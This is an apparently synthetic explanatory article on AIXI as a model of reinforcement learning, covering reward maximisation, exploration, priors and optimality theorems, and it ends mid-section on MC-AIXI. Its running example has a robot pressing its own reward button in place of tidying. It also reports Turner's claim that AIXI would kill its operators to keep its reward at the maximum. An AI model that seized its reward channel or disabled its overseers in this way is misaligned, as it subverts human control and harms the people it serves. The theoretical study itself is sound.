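# AIXI and reward maximisation as models of reinforcement learning

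## What AIXI is and what is in dispute

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learning agent. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict data from an unknown source with decision theory, which describes how to act when the probabilities are known. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly. Researchers use it as a model and prove theorems about it in the hope of learning about powerful agents in general.

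They disagree about whether that hope is reasonable. Some expect practical reinforcement learning systems to resemble AIXI more as they grow stronger. Others think that current training methods produce a different kind of system, and that "it maximises reward" describes a trained system poorly.

### The loop and its vocabulary

At each step, an agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation (a camera image, for example) and a reward, which is a single number. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a practical reason for separating the reward from the rest of the input: people will eventually be the agent's environment, and they want to tell the agent what is good and bad, not the other way round.

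A robot is in a room with trash on the floor and a button on the wall. At each step it can put trash away, press the button, or do neither. Putting trash away earns a reward of 0.5. Pressing the button earns 1 if a wire connects it to the reward and 0 otherwise. Doing neither earns nothing, and pressing the button never moves any trash. This example adapts a case from Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), in which a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it drops trash in the can. Turner asks whether the robot will one day try to press the button itself.

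Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, set out the standard definitions. A *history* is the complete record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each history and action. Both rules may depend on the entire history.

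Most textbook reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state, without the rest of the history, contains everything relevant to what comes next. The assumption has become habitual. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that many papers open their background section with "Consider a Markov decision process defined by the tuple". In the robot's room, the assumption fails if the state is just the camera image. The wire runs behind the wall, so the image looks the same with or without it, and only the record of earlier presses can show whether it is there. Adding some memory to the state can fix this. For AIXI, Hutter takes this fix to its limit and uses the whole history as the state.

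The agent's performance from step t onwards is its *return*, the discounted sum of future rewards:

$$R_t=(1-\gamma)\left(r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots\right)$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. The factor in front only rescales the sum, so that rewards between 0 and 1 give a return between 0 and 1. A robot that puts trash away forever has a return of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, a robot that presses once and then goes back to the trash gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if there is a wire and 0.45 if there isn't. The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent has to look. At γ = 0.9, all rewards after the first 44 steps together add at most 0.01 to the return.

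Returns vary with chance, so theorists compare policies by their *value*, which is the expected return given the history so far. The value of a single action, usually written Q, is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. The two are linked by the Bellman equation:

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,V(h')\right]$$

Here h is the history, a the action, r the reward that follows, and h′ the history one step later. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of h′.

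Hutter uses chess to explain why the agent should maximise the whole sum of rewards and not just the next one. If the only reward comes at the end of a won game, an agent that maximises the next reward has nothing to guide it for most of the game. Rewarding it for captured pieces would not be enough, because an agent that looks one move ahead and takes whatever it can plays very bad chess.

An agent can learn a good policy in two broad ways. A *model-based* agent learns to predict the environment and uses the predictions to choose actions. The robot, for example, would form a belief about the wire and work out what follows. A *model-free* agent learns values or a policy directly from experience, without predicting the environment. It might keep a running estimate of the return after each action, or it might use a *policy gradient* method, such as REINFORCE, PPO or GRPO, which makes sampled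 actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed. AIXI is model-based. According to Kim and Lee, so was every other agent with an established optimality proof in fully general environments before their own, but they describe model-free learning as the dominant approach in practice. The best-understood ideal therefore works differently from the most-used algorithms, which is one reason the comparison between them is contentious.

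### AIXI's action formula

If the agent knows the true environment, which Hutter writes as μ, it has to plan but has nothing to learn. The best policy is then the one with the highest expected total reward under μ. Hutter calls this agent AIμ. AIXI replaces the unknown μ with ξ, a weighted average of all possible environments. The name is "AIξ" spelled out.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line, for an agent that lives m steps and now stands at step k:

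$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left[r_k+\cdots+r_m\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over programs q. U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and the condition under the sum admits only programs that, when given the actions a₁ to aₘ, print exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The steps before k have already happened, so a program must reproduce the entire history to be counted. The steps from k onwards are hypothetical, and the program's output for them is its prediction. A program that gets even one past camera image wrong is permanently excluded, and AIXI learns only through this elimination. Each program is deterministic, but the formula also covers chance, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture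 of deterministic ones.

Each program $q$ that reproduces the history has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a quantitative form of Occam's razor. Hutter also credits Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence. Long programs therefore get less weight, but never zero.

The term in square brackets is the total reward from now to the end of the agent's lifetime. This version has no discount factor because a finite lifetime already keeps the sum finite.

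The remaining part, the alternating maxima and sums, is how the agent plans. Each sum averages over the environment's possible responses. Each maximum picks the best action given the responses received up to that point. The maximum over the next action is inside the sum over the current response, so the next action can depend on what the agent has just seen. The calculation can be drawn as a tree that branches alternately into actions and responses until step m. Computer scientists call it expectimax. It resembles the minimax search of a chess program, but uses an average where minimax uses the opponent's best reply.

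Suppose that the robot has never pressed the button and that only two programs have survived (the real formula would have infinitely many). A 100-bit program describes a room without a wire, and a 102-bit program describes a room with one. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer, so AIXI gives the wire a probability of 0.2. With two steps left, AIXI puts trash away, because two steps of trash earn 1, whereas pressing first and then doing whichever turned out better earns 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average. With ten steps left, AIXI presses the button, because trash earns 5 and pressing first earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6 on average. In general, with n steps left, a trial press is worthwhile when the probability of the wire exceeds 1/(n + 1).

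The trial press is worthwhile only because AIXI sees its result before choosing the next action. An agent that had to fix all ten actions in advance would never press, because each press in a fixed plan yields an average reward of 0.2, while each step of trash yields 0.5. AIXI explores in this sense without a separate instruction to do so, and stops when it expects no further benefit from exploring.

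Kim and Lee use a more compact notation that moves the sum over programs into the environment. Take a collection of environments ν, give each a prior weight w(ν), and define the *mixture environment* ξ as their weighted average:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here e stands for an observation together with its reward, and the double bar means "given these actions". AIXI is the optimal policy in ξ when the collection contains all computable environments and the weights favour the simple ones. It is therefore *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that it has the highest expected return under its own prior beliefs. This is weaker than having the highest return in the environment it is actually in, and theorems about AIXI need further conditions to get from the first property to the second.

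The one-line formula leaves the lifetime m and the universal computer U unspecified. Changing U alters the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, the size of an interpreter that translates between the two machines, so theorists often treat the choice as unimportant. But in the robot's case, a difference of two bits was enough to decide between trash and button at some lifetimes, so a fixed difference can still have a large effect.

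In AIXI's formula, the reward is part of what program q prints, just as the camera image is. The formula adds up the predicted rewards regardless of what produces them, and it has no term for trash. If the program with the wire is the right one, each press counts for 1 and the trash stays on the floor. The wire is part of the *reward channel*, the physical process that produces a reward and delivers it to the learner. AIXI treats that process as one more part of the world to predict and, where possible, to use.

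### Whether real systems approach it

Turner accepts this picture of AIXI and is, if anything, more pessimistic. He expects that unless its operators gave it something like a constant reward, AIXI would kill them and then keep its reward at the maximum forever. But he considers this irrelevant in practice. As far as he knows, neither AIXI nor AIXItl (Hutter's version with limits on computing time and program length) is the limiting form of any real intelligence trained by reinforcement learning. This is because, in his view, reward in a learning algorithm reinforces certain ways of acting and does not give the system a goal.

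AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that announced its launch in July 2026, holds nearly the opposite view. Its staff expect long-horizon continual learners, which keep learning for as long as they act, to approach some form of AIXI as they grow more powerful. They add that this claim needs to be made more rigorous, and that they are unsure of both the trajectory and how closely the learners would converge on AIXI. They do not know how best to model agents that are part of the world and reason about themselves as they improve, or how limits on computation and model size interact with the preference for simple hypotheses. They also ask how an ideal predictor would correct for the fact that Solomonoff's weights do not quite add up to proper probabilities, and whether some other predictor, computable in the same limiting sense, is better than Solomonoff's.

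One member of the group provisionally falls back on the more modest claim that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. That could be true even if nothing ever converged to AIXI, and a model that shows a problem clearly can still be useful.

A commenter on the announcement distinguishes two readings of the convergence claim. The first is the theoretical claim that one can define a sequence of long-horizon agents that converges to something like AIXI, which the commenter finds plausible. The second is a forecast that AI systems trained by the popular methods will converge to something like AIXI as they become more capable and their horizons lengthen. The commenter sees little reason to expect this, mainly because developers use reward as a signal to bring out behaviour they want, and would not keep a training method if that signal stopped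 working.

Turner and AIXI Labs could both be right, because they make claims about different kinds of learner. Turner wrote about existing algorithms, and a note he added in 2023 narrows the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. He also allows that some other reinforcement learning algorithm might produce agents that tend towards optimising reward. AIXI Labs makes its claim about continual learners with long horizons, whereas current practice, as the commenter describes it, is pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in separate episodes. The two claims conflict only if today's methods, scaled up or extended, become the kind of learner AIXI Labs means.

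Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, that AIXI is a learning algorithm. Its proper counterpart is therefore a network architecture together with a training procedure. The right comparison for a finished language model is an AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

The same report treats AIXI as the upper bound of machine intelligence, on a measure that averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI has the top score by definition. But a system can raise its score by doing well at more tasks, without choosing its actions the way AIXI does. The robot in the room without a wire would score the same whether it wanted a tidy room or reward. Genewein and colleagues themselves say that a significant gap remains between AIXI theory and current practice.

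### Three claims in one phrase

Much of the argument depends on which of three things "it maximises reward" means. A policy is *selected by reward* if training changed it in the direction of higher reward. It is *reward-optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return. It *aims at reward* if it chooses what gets more reward when reward and the task favour different choices. Turner uses *reward optimiser* for a strong form of aiming at reward, in which an agent gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. This definition is in terms of choices, so an agent can satisfy it without any explicit internal representation of reward.

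A policy can be selected by reward without being reward-optimal. With the wire in place, an untrained robot that wanders about might happen to put trash away in one step out of five, earning 0.1 per step. Training makes the rewarded actions more likely until the robot puts trash away at every step and earns 0.5. If it never pressed the button during training, reward never made pressing more likely, and the trained policy earns half of what constant pressing would.

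A reward-optimal policy also need not aim at reward. If the wire is removed, the same robot's policy becomes reward-optimal because of how the room is built, since nothing in it gives more than 0.5 reward per step. Yet the policy may amount to a rule such as "if there is trash in view, pick it up". A robot following that rule would still go to the trash after watching someone reconnect the wire.

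Pressing a connected button would not by itself prove that a robot aims at reward, either. A robot with a mere habit of pressing would press in both rooms. The telling sign is that the choice changes with the wiring once the robot knows about it: button when there is a wire, trash when there is none. (Turner's own comparison is stricter still, since in it the trash would pay nothing.)

People most often argue that because training selects for reward, the trained system must pursue reward. Turner objects that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever goes along with it. If a robot gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that optimise for it. These cases show that the inference is invalid, but not that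 its conclusion is false for any given system. Turner himself thinks that some people care about reward for its own sake and that capable trained agents will probably have weaker, secondary values concerning it.

AIXI fits the three claims in an unusual way. It aims at reward by definition, but it was not selected by training, and it need not be reward-optimal in the room it occupies. If the wire is in place but the program that describes it is five bits longer than its rival, instead of two as before, AIXI gives the wire a probability of about 0.03. With ten steps left, that is below the threshold of 1/11, so AIXI puts trash away and earns 5 when it could have earned 10. For those ten steps, it behaves exactly like the trained robot. With a hundred steps left, the threshold for AIXI falls to 1/101, so it presses the button at once, while the trained robot keeps putting trash away unless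 something in its training has made pressing likely.

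## What is proved about AIXI

AIXI's best guarantee is about prediction and comes from Solomonoff's theory. Suppose a deterministic, computable rule generates an endless sequence of bits, and a predictor weighs programs as AIXI does. Over the whole sequence, the predictor makes at most K mistakes, where K is the sequence's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it.

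A counting argument explains the bound, and it also applies to the robot's room. Suppose the robot predicts each camera image and reward by a weighted vote among the surviving programs. Whenever the winning prediction is wrong, programs with at least half of the surviving weight have failed, and AIXI discards them. The weights initially sum to at most 1, so after n mistakes at most $2^{-n}$ is left. The program for the true room never fails, so if it is 100 bits long, it keeps its weight of $2^{-100}$. The robot can therefore make at most 100 mistakes in its life.

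In an environment with chance, no agent can avoid wrong predictions, but the total gap between AIXI's probabilities and the true ones stays small. The limit on this gap again grows with the complexity of the environment. The theorem requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's set of hypotheses must contain the true environment. For AIXI, this means the environment must be computable.

The bound covers only the consequences of actions that AIXI takes. If the robot puts trash away at every step, the 100-bit program without the wire and the 102-bit program with it predict exactly the same images and rewards. Both programs are always correct, so AIXI makes no mistakes, but its credence in the wire stays at 0.2 forever and it learns nothing about the button. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of its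 own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions that it doesn't take. Most of the difficulties in the theory of AIXI come from this limitation.

### Bayes-optimality and self-optimisation

The value of a policy π in the mixture environment is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises the left side of this equation, so its Bayes-optimality needs no proof. Hutter derives two further properties from the equation in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*.

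AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, which is impossible because AIXI maximises that average. This result does little to recommend AIXI, since Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy, the class contains environments that reward exactly that policy and punish the others, so no other policy can match it in every environment.

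The other property, *self-optimisation*, has more content. Suppose that for some class of environments there is a policy whose average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of the class as its lifetime grows. Then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class does so too. The proof takes one line. Call the difference between the best possible value in an environment and the value that a policy gets there its *shortfall*, written D. For the true environment μ, the Bayes-optimal policy π\* and the successful policy π,

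$$w(\mu)\,D^{\pi^*}_{\mu}\;\le\;\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,D^{\pi^*}_{\nu}\;\le\;\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,D^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

The left inequality holds because no shortfall is negative, and the right one because π\* has the highest weighted average value. If the shortfalls of π shrink to zero in every environment, the sum on the right shrinks to zero, and so must the shortfall of π\* in the true environment. However, bounding that shortfall requires dividing the sum by w(μ). For an environment with a 100-bit program, this introduces a factor of about $2^{100}$, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for a very long time.

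Hutter applies the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, which he defines as those in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. A simple successful policy acts at random for the first $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ steps, estimates how the environment works, and exploits the estimate for the rest. In a lifetime of a million steps, it would explore for 10,000. The random phase and the errors in the estimate each lower the average reward by an amount of order $m^{-1/3}$, which is about a hundredth in this example, up to a constant that depends on the environment.

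With discounting, the same result requires a horizon that lengthens as the agent ages, which happens if the reward at step k has weight 1/k². The usual fixed discount factor keeps the horizon constant. At γ = 0.9, nearly all the weight on future rewards falls within the next 44 steps, so a long phase of exploration never becomes a negligible part of the horizon.

The theorem also does not apply to the class of all computable environments, for which Hutter designed AIXI. In one such environment, the agent chooses between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, with no way back. Another environment is the same with the doors swapped. No policy can do well in both, so no policy is self-optimising in a class that contains them.

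### When exploration stops

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker condition than self-optimisation. It requires only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, so an agent can still achieve it after an irreversible mistake. AIXI is not always asymptotically optimal.

Take the robot with a discount factor of 0.9, and let p be its credence that the untried button is wired. If it never presses, its return is 0.5. If it presses once and the button works, it can go on pressing for a return of 1. If the button does nothing, it goes back to the trash for a return of 0.45. Pressing is better when

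$$p+0.45\,(1-p)>0.5,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\tfrac{1}{11}$$

This is the same threshold as with ten steps left and no discounting, because at γ = 0.9 the weights of all future steps add up to ten times the weight of the next step. For a general discount factor γ, the threshold is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which falls as γ rises, so more patient agents press at lower credences.

When the program with the wire is five bits longer than its rival, p is 1/33 and AIXI puts trash away, as before. Putting trash away gives it no evidence about the wire, so at the next step it has the same choice and the same credence, and it puts trash away again. If the wire is there, AIXI forever earns half of what it could. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) point out more generally, in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, that a Bayesian agent can fail to reach optimal behaviour even in a finite class of deterministic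 environments, with positive weight on every one of them. Their own agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that it hasn't ruled out. A robot that was optimistic in this way would press at any positive credence, and would either find the wire or rule it out.

A lucky early press would have been enough for AIXI in this example, but no finite number of presses is always enough. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work out a case in which the button may start to work at some later date. A simplified AIXI gives probability 1/2 to a button that never works, 1/4 to one that works from the start, and spreads the rest over later starting dates. The payoffs and the discount factor are the same as in the robot example. At first, a press is worth 0.5875 on average, so the agent should explore. But if it presses at step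 100 and gets nothing, the probability it gives to the button ever working falls to 1/103. Even assuming generously that any working button would work at once, another press is now worth only about 0.455, so the agent never presses again and will not find out if the button begins to work at step 1,000.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would at least be optimal on average in the long run. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes his result as covering every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior in the class of all computable stochastic environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the weaker claim that some universal priors prevent AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour. On either account, Bayes-optimality does not guarantee asymptotic optimality. Conversely,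 Kim and Lee prove that an agent which eventually comes within ε of optimal in every environment of a class also comes within ε of Bayes-optimal.

### No deterministic agent can do it

Lattimore and Hutter distinguish two grades of asymptotic optimality. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of its shortfall over time goes to zero, which permits infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they become rare. They prove that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. AIXI picks one best action after each history, so the theorem applies to it as it does to every other deterministic agent.

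The proof starts with any deterministic robot in a room where trash gives a reward of 0.5 and the button gives none. To become optimal there, the robot must eventually stop making long runs of presses. With a discount factor of 0.9, three presses in a row already count as long, because they take up 27 per cent of the weight in the return. So after some step T, the robot never again presses three times in a row. The proof then uses a second room, identical up to step T, in which three consecutive presses after T switch on a reward of 1 for the third press and every later one. The robot sees no difference between the rooms, so it behaves identically in both. In the second room it gets a return of at most 0.5, whereas pressing continuously from any step after T would give at least 0.81. For discount functions in general, Lattimore and Hutter show a shortfall of at least 1/4 at every step after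 T.

The problem remains even if the robot only has to be nearly optimal. If the runs are long enough to take up a third of the weight, a robot that makes infinitely many of them loses more than 1/6 each time in the original room, while one that gives them up loses at least 1/6 in the altered room. So no deterministic policy can stay within a margin smaller than 1/6 of the optimum in all these environments. The argument depends on the policy being deterministic, because whoever builds the altered room has to know T in advance.

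An agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal, at least in deterministic environments with a fixed discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter construct one that keeps a list of all the environments and usually acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it instead begins a burst of random actions about log t steps long. The bursts become rarer, so the average reward lost to them tends to zero. They also grow longer, so no reward stays out of reach merely because it takes many steps to unlock. Lattimore and Hutter expect, but do not prove, that AIXI with similar bursts added would also be weakly asymptotically optimal.

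Whether any policy can be even weakly optimal also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and no policy is weakly optimal. This is because exploring for long enough to find what matters over such a horizon takes up a constant fraction of the agent's life so far.

### Priors that dictate a policy

In prediction, the choice of the universal computer U changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. For almost any behaviour, there is a universal prior under which AIXI behaves that way.

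Their construction, the *dogmatic prior*, starts from an ordinary mixture ξ and any computable policy π. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. At the first deviation, ν switches to a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They then mix the two, with a small number ε:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal prior, because ξ gives every computable environment some weight. But the agent's credence in ν is 1/(1 + ε), and it stays there as long as the agent follows π, because ν and ξ then make the same predictions. Deviating from π leads to hell if ν is true and to a return of at most 1 otherwise, so the expected return from deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects a return above ε from doing so.

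For the robot, let π be the rule "put trash away at every fifth step and otherwise do nothing", and let ε be 0.05. AIXI is then about 95 per cent certain that any departure from the rule leads to hell, and it values a departure at less than 0.048. At γ = 0.9, the rule is worth at least 0.08 at every point of its cycle. AIXI would risk departing only from a policy that yields almost no reward, so once it has learned how much reward this rule yields, it keeps to the rule and never discovers that it could put trash away at every step.

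The same construction undermines the measure of intelligence on which AIXI has the highest score by definition. AIXI is guaranteed that score only if it and the measure use the same universal computer. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on one computer can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure built on another, and that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen measure. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, although it may still serve as a gold standard.

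How much this matters depends on whether bad priors are rare. The dogmatic prior is artificial, and nobody would choose it by accident. A reasonable-looking computer might give AIXI a sensible prior, but proving this would require a definition of a natural universal computer, and Leike and Hutter report that attempts to find one have not succeeded. Even a prior that is not perverse can settle an agent's behaviour permanently, as with the robot that never presses at a credence of 1/33, where five bits are enough.

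### What can be computed

Computing AIXI's actions requires identifying the programs that reproduce its history. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are just slow. Running more programs for longer improves the estimate of the matching programs' combined weight, but it is never certain how close the estimate is.

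A quantity is *limit computable*, a weaker condition than being computable, if some program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even if it never signals that it has settled. Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that AIXI is not even limit computable, but that ε-optimal approximations to it are. AIXI has to pick the best action, and if two actions have almost the same value, tiny revisions to the estimates can keep reversing their order. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can stop switching once its estimates are accurate enough.

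A deterministic policy must be incomputable to be weakly asymptotically optimal. For any computable deterministic policy, Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment that computes the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 for every other action. This environment is computable, and the policy receives no reward at any step. Leike does, however, give a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that is limit computable. The counterexample is limited because it requires an environment that is about as complex as the agent and designed to defeat it. Lattimore and Hutter remark that the world does not generally appear to be adversarial in this way, but that an environment containing another learning agent might be.

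Limit computability does not bound how long an approximation takes to get close to the limit. The intelligence measure is also incomputable, and Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing computing resources to achieve linear gains in measured intelligence.

### Thompson sampling

An agent can recover asymptotic optimality by giving up Bayes-optimality while keeping Bayesian beliefs. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study an agent that draws one environment at random, with probability equal to its current credence in that environment. The agent follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, a stretch of steps long enough to contain nearly all the weight of the return. Then it updates its beliefs and draws again.

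In the wired room, AIXI never presses if it gives the wire a credence of 1/33. With the same credence, a robot that draws programs needs 33 attempts on average to draw the right one, which takes about 1,450 steps with a horizon of 44 steps. Its first press removes all doubt, and from the next draw onwards it presses at every step.

The theorem holds for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. It establishes asymptotic optimality *in mean*, meaning that the expected shortfall goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues explain informally why this works. The agent's credence in the true environment never goes to zero, so it draws that environment infinitely often and thoroughly learns what the best policy does. It will also eventually draw any false hypothesis that predicts something better, test the prediction, and find it wrong.

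Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, however. Leike and colleagues describe a detour that takes two steps to test and might start giving reward at any time. However often the agent has tried the detour, under some untested hypotheses it has started giving reward since the last attempt, so the agent returns to it infinitely often. After the first step, the agent would do better to turn back, but it is committed to the policy it drew. At γ = 0.9, its value at that moment is at least 0.045 below optimal each time.

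The later agent Inq avoids the problem by exploring with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain. It is strongly asymptotically optimal for a fixed discount factor, which does not contradict the impossibility theorem because Inq chooses at random when to explore. A related agent, BayesExp, explores whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time.

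| Kind of asymptotic optimality | What goes to zero | Agent that has it | AIXI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | the shortfall itself, with probability 1 | Inq, for a fixed discount factor | no |
| In mean | the expected shortfall | Thompson sampling | no |
| Weak | the shortfall averaged over time | BayesExp, if its horizon grows more slowly than its age | no |

Exploring to get these guarantees can greatly reduce the reward an agent expects under its own beliefs. Leike and colleagues give the example of a row of levers in which one safe lever always gives a reward slightly below 1, exactly one of n others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. If the safe lever gives 0.99, there are 100 others, and the agent has 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal policy pulls the safe lever every time and loses a total of 1 compared with an agent that knows the right lever. Thompson sampling spends about 50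 steps on levers that give nothing.

Asymptotic optimality does not by itself bound the *regret*, which is the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent's regret per step goes to zero if the environment is *recoverable* and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. In a recoverable environment, an agent that switches to the optimal policy late can regain most of the value it would have had by following that policy from the start. A fixed discount factor meets the horizon condition but makes recoverability very demanding, because the agent must recover ever more fully within a horizon that never lengthens.

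### Exploration and traps

Many real mistakes are irreversible. A *trap* is a situation from which high reward can no longer be reached. Asymptotic optimality does not require an agent to avoid traps, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. In a trap where every action gives 0 reward, all policies are equally good, so the agent satisfies the definition.

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and assume that its actual environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. They prove that for any event, such as the agent's own destruction, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent no longer has recognisable opportunities to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

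The proof rests on a lemma that such an agent must keep trying every sequence of actions for as long as the occasion for it recurs. Suppose it tried some sequence only seven times, although the occasion kept recurring. There is a computable environment that matches the real one until the eighth attempt and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. The agent would have the same experiences in both environments and would fall short in the second forever, which contradicts its optimality. So it must make the eighth attempt, and by the same reasoning the ninth, and so on without end. If one of these sequences has a one per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, its probability of surviving n attempts is at most $0.99^n$, which goes to zero.

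The slightly milder conclusion for weakly optimal agents is that either the event happens or opportunities for it stop occurring regularly. Cohen and colleagues place Thompson sampling in this group, although Leike and colleagues had left open whether it is weakly optimal. According to Cohen and colleagues, it tries everything in the required sense regardless, as do BayesExp and Inq, even where near-maximal reward is available.

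The theorem allows an alternative to destruction, which the paper's title calls incapacitation. The authors argue that a capable agent in the real world always has the means to destroy itself, so losing those means entails an enormous loss of ability. This is plausible for a robot locked in a cell, but less obviously right for one that has made its surroundings permanently safe, which the theorem would put in the same category. The authors concede that "incapacitation" would not suit a chess program.

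An alternative agent, called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The probability that it hands over control depends on how much it expects to learn, and goes to zero over time. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, provided its horizon stays bounded. This guarantee is modest, and Mentee's safety depends on the mentor never doing anything disastrous.

AIXI's reluctance to explore looks better when exploration can be fatal. Suppose the robot's room is changed again so that pressing an unwired button ends all reward forever. A failed press now gives a return of 0 instead of 0.45, so pressing is worthwhile only if p > 1/2. Greater patience no longer lowers this threshold. With γ = 0.99, a harmless test is worthwhile once p exceeds 1/101, but a potentially fatal one still requires p > 1/2.

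With a credence of 0.4 that it is in the wired room, AIXI does not press the button. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually press it, because it has to find the reward if it is in the wired room, and it cannot tell which room it is in until it presses. Pressing doubles the agent's reward in the wired room and loses everything in the other, but the agent meets the definition of asymptotic optimality either way. In both rooms, not pressing is AIXI's best decision given its beliefs, but it is actually the best action only in the room where the button is fatal.

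## Agents that search ahead: MC-AIXI, AlphaZero and MuZero

AIXI decides whether to press the button by searching a tree of possible futures. Practical systems copy this planning more directly than any other part of AIXI, but none can copy it in full. If the robot has three actions and the room has four possible responses to each, the tree has 12 branches at every step and about 62 billion paths after ten steps. For each path, AIXI also needs the combined weight of all the programs that fit it, which no computer can calculate exactly.

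*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) replaces AIXI's learning and planning with methods that a workstation can run. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, learns with a mixture of small predictive models instead of a mixture of all programs. It plans by sampling possible futures instead of going through all of them.

### Suffix trees in place of programs

In the notation of the mixture environment, AIXI chooses

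$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{e_{t+m}}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+m}r_i\right]\sum_{\rho}2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:t+m}\,\|\,a_{1:t+m})$$

and MC-AIXI-CTW tries to choose

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{e_{t+m}}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+m}r_i\right]\sum_{T}2^{-\Gamma(T)}\,\Pr(e_{1:t+m}\,|\,T,a_{1:t+m})$$

The formulas differ only in the last sum. In the first, ρ ranges over all computable environments, and K(ρ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ρ. In the second, T ranges over all *prediction suffix trees* up to some maximum depth, and Γ(T) is the length in bits of a code for the shape of T. Both formulas favour simple models, but a computer can calculate the last sum in the second one exactly.

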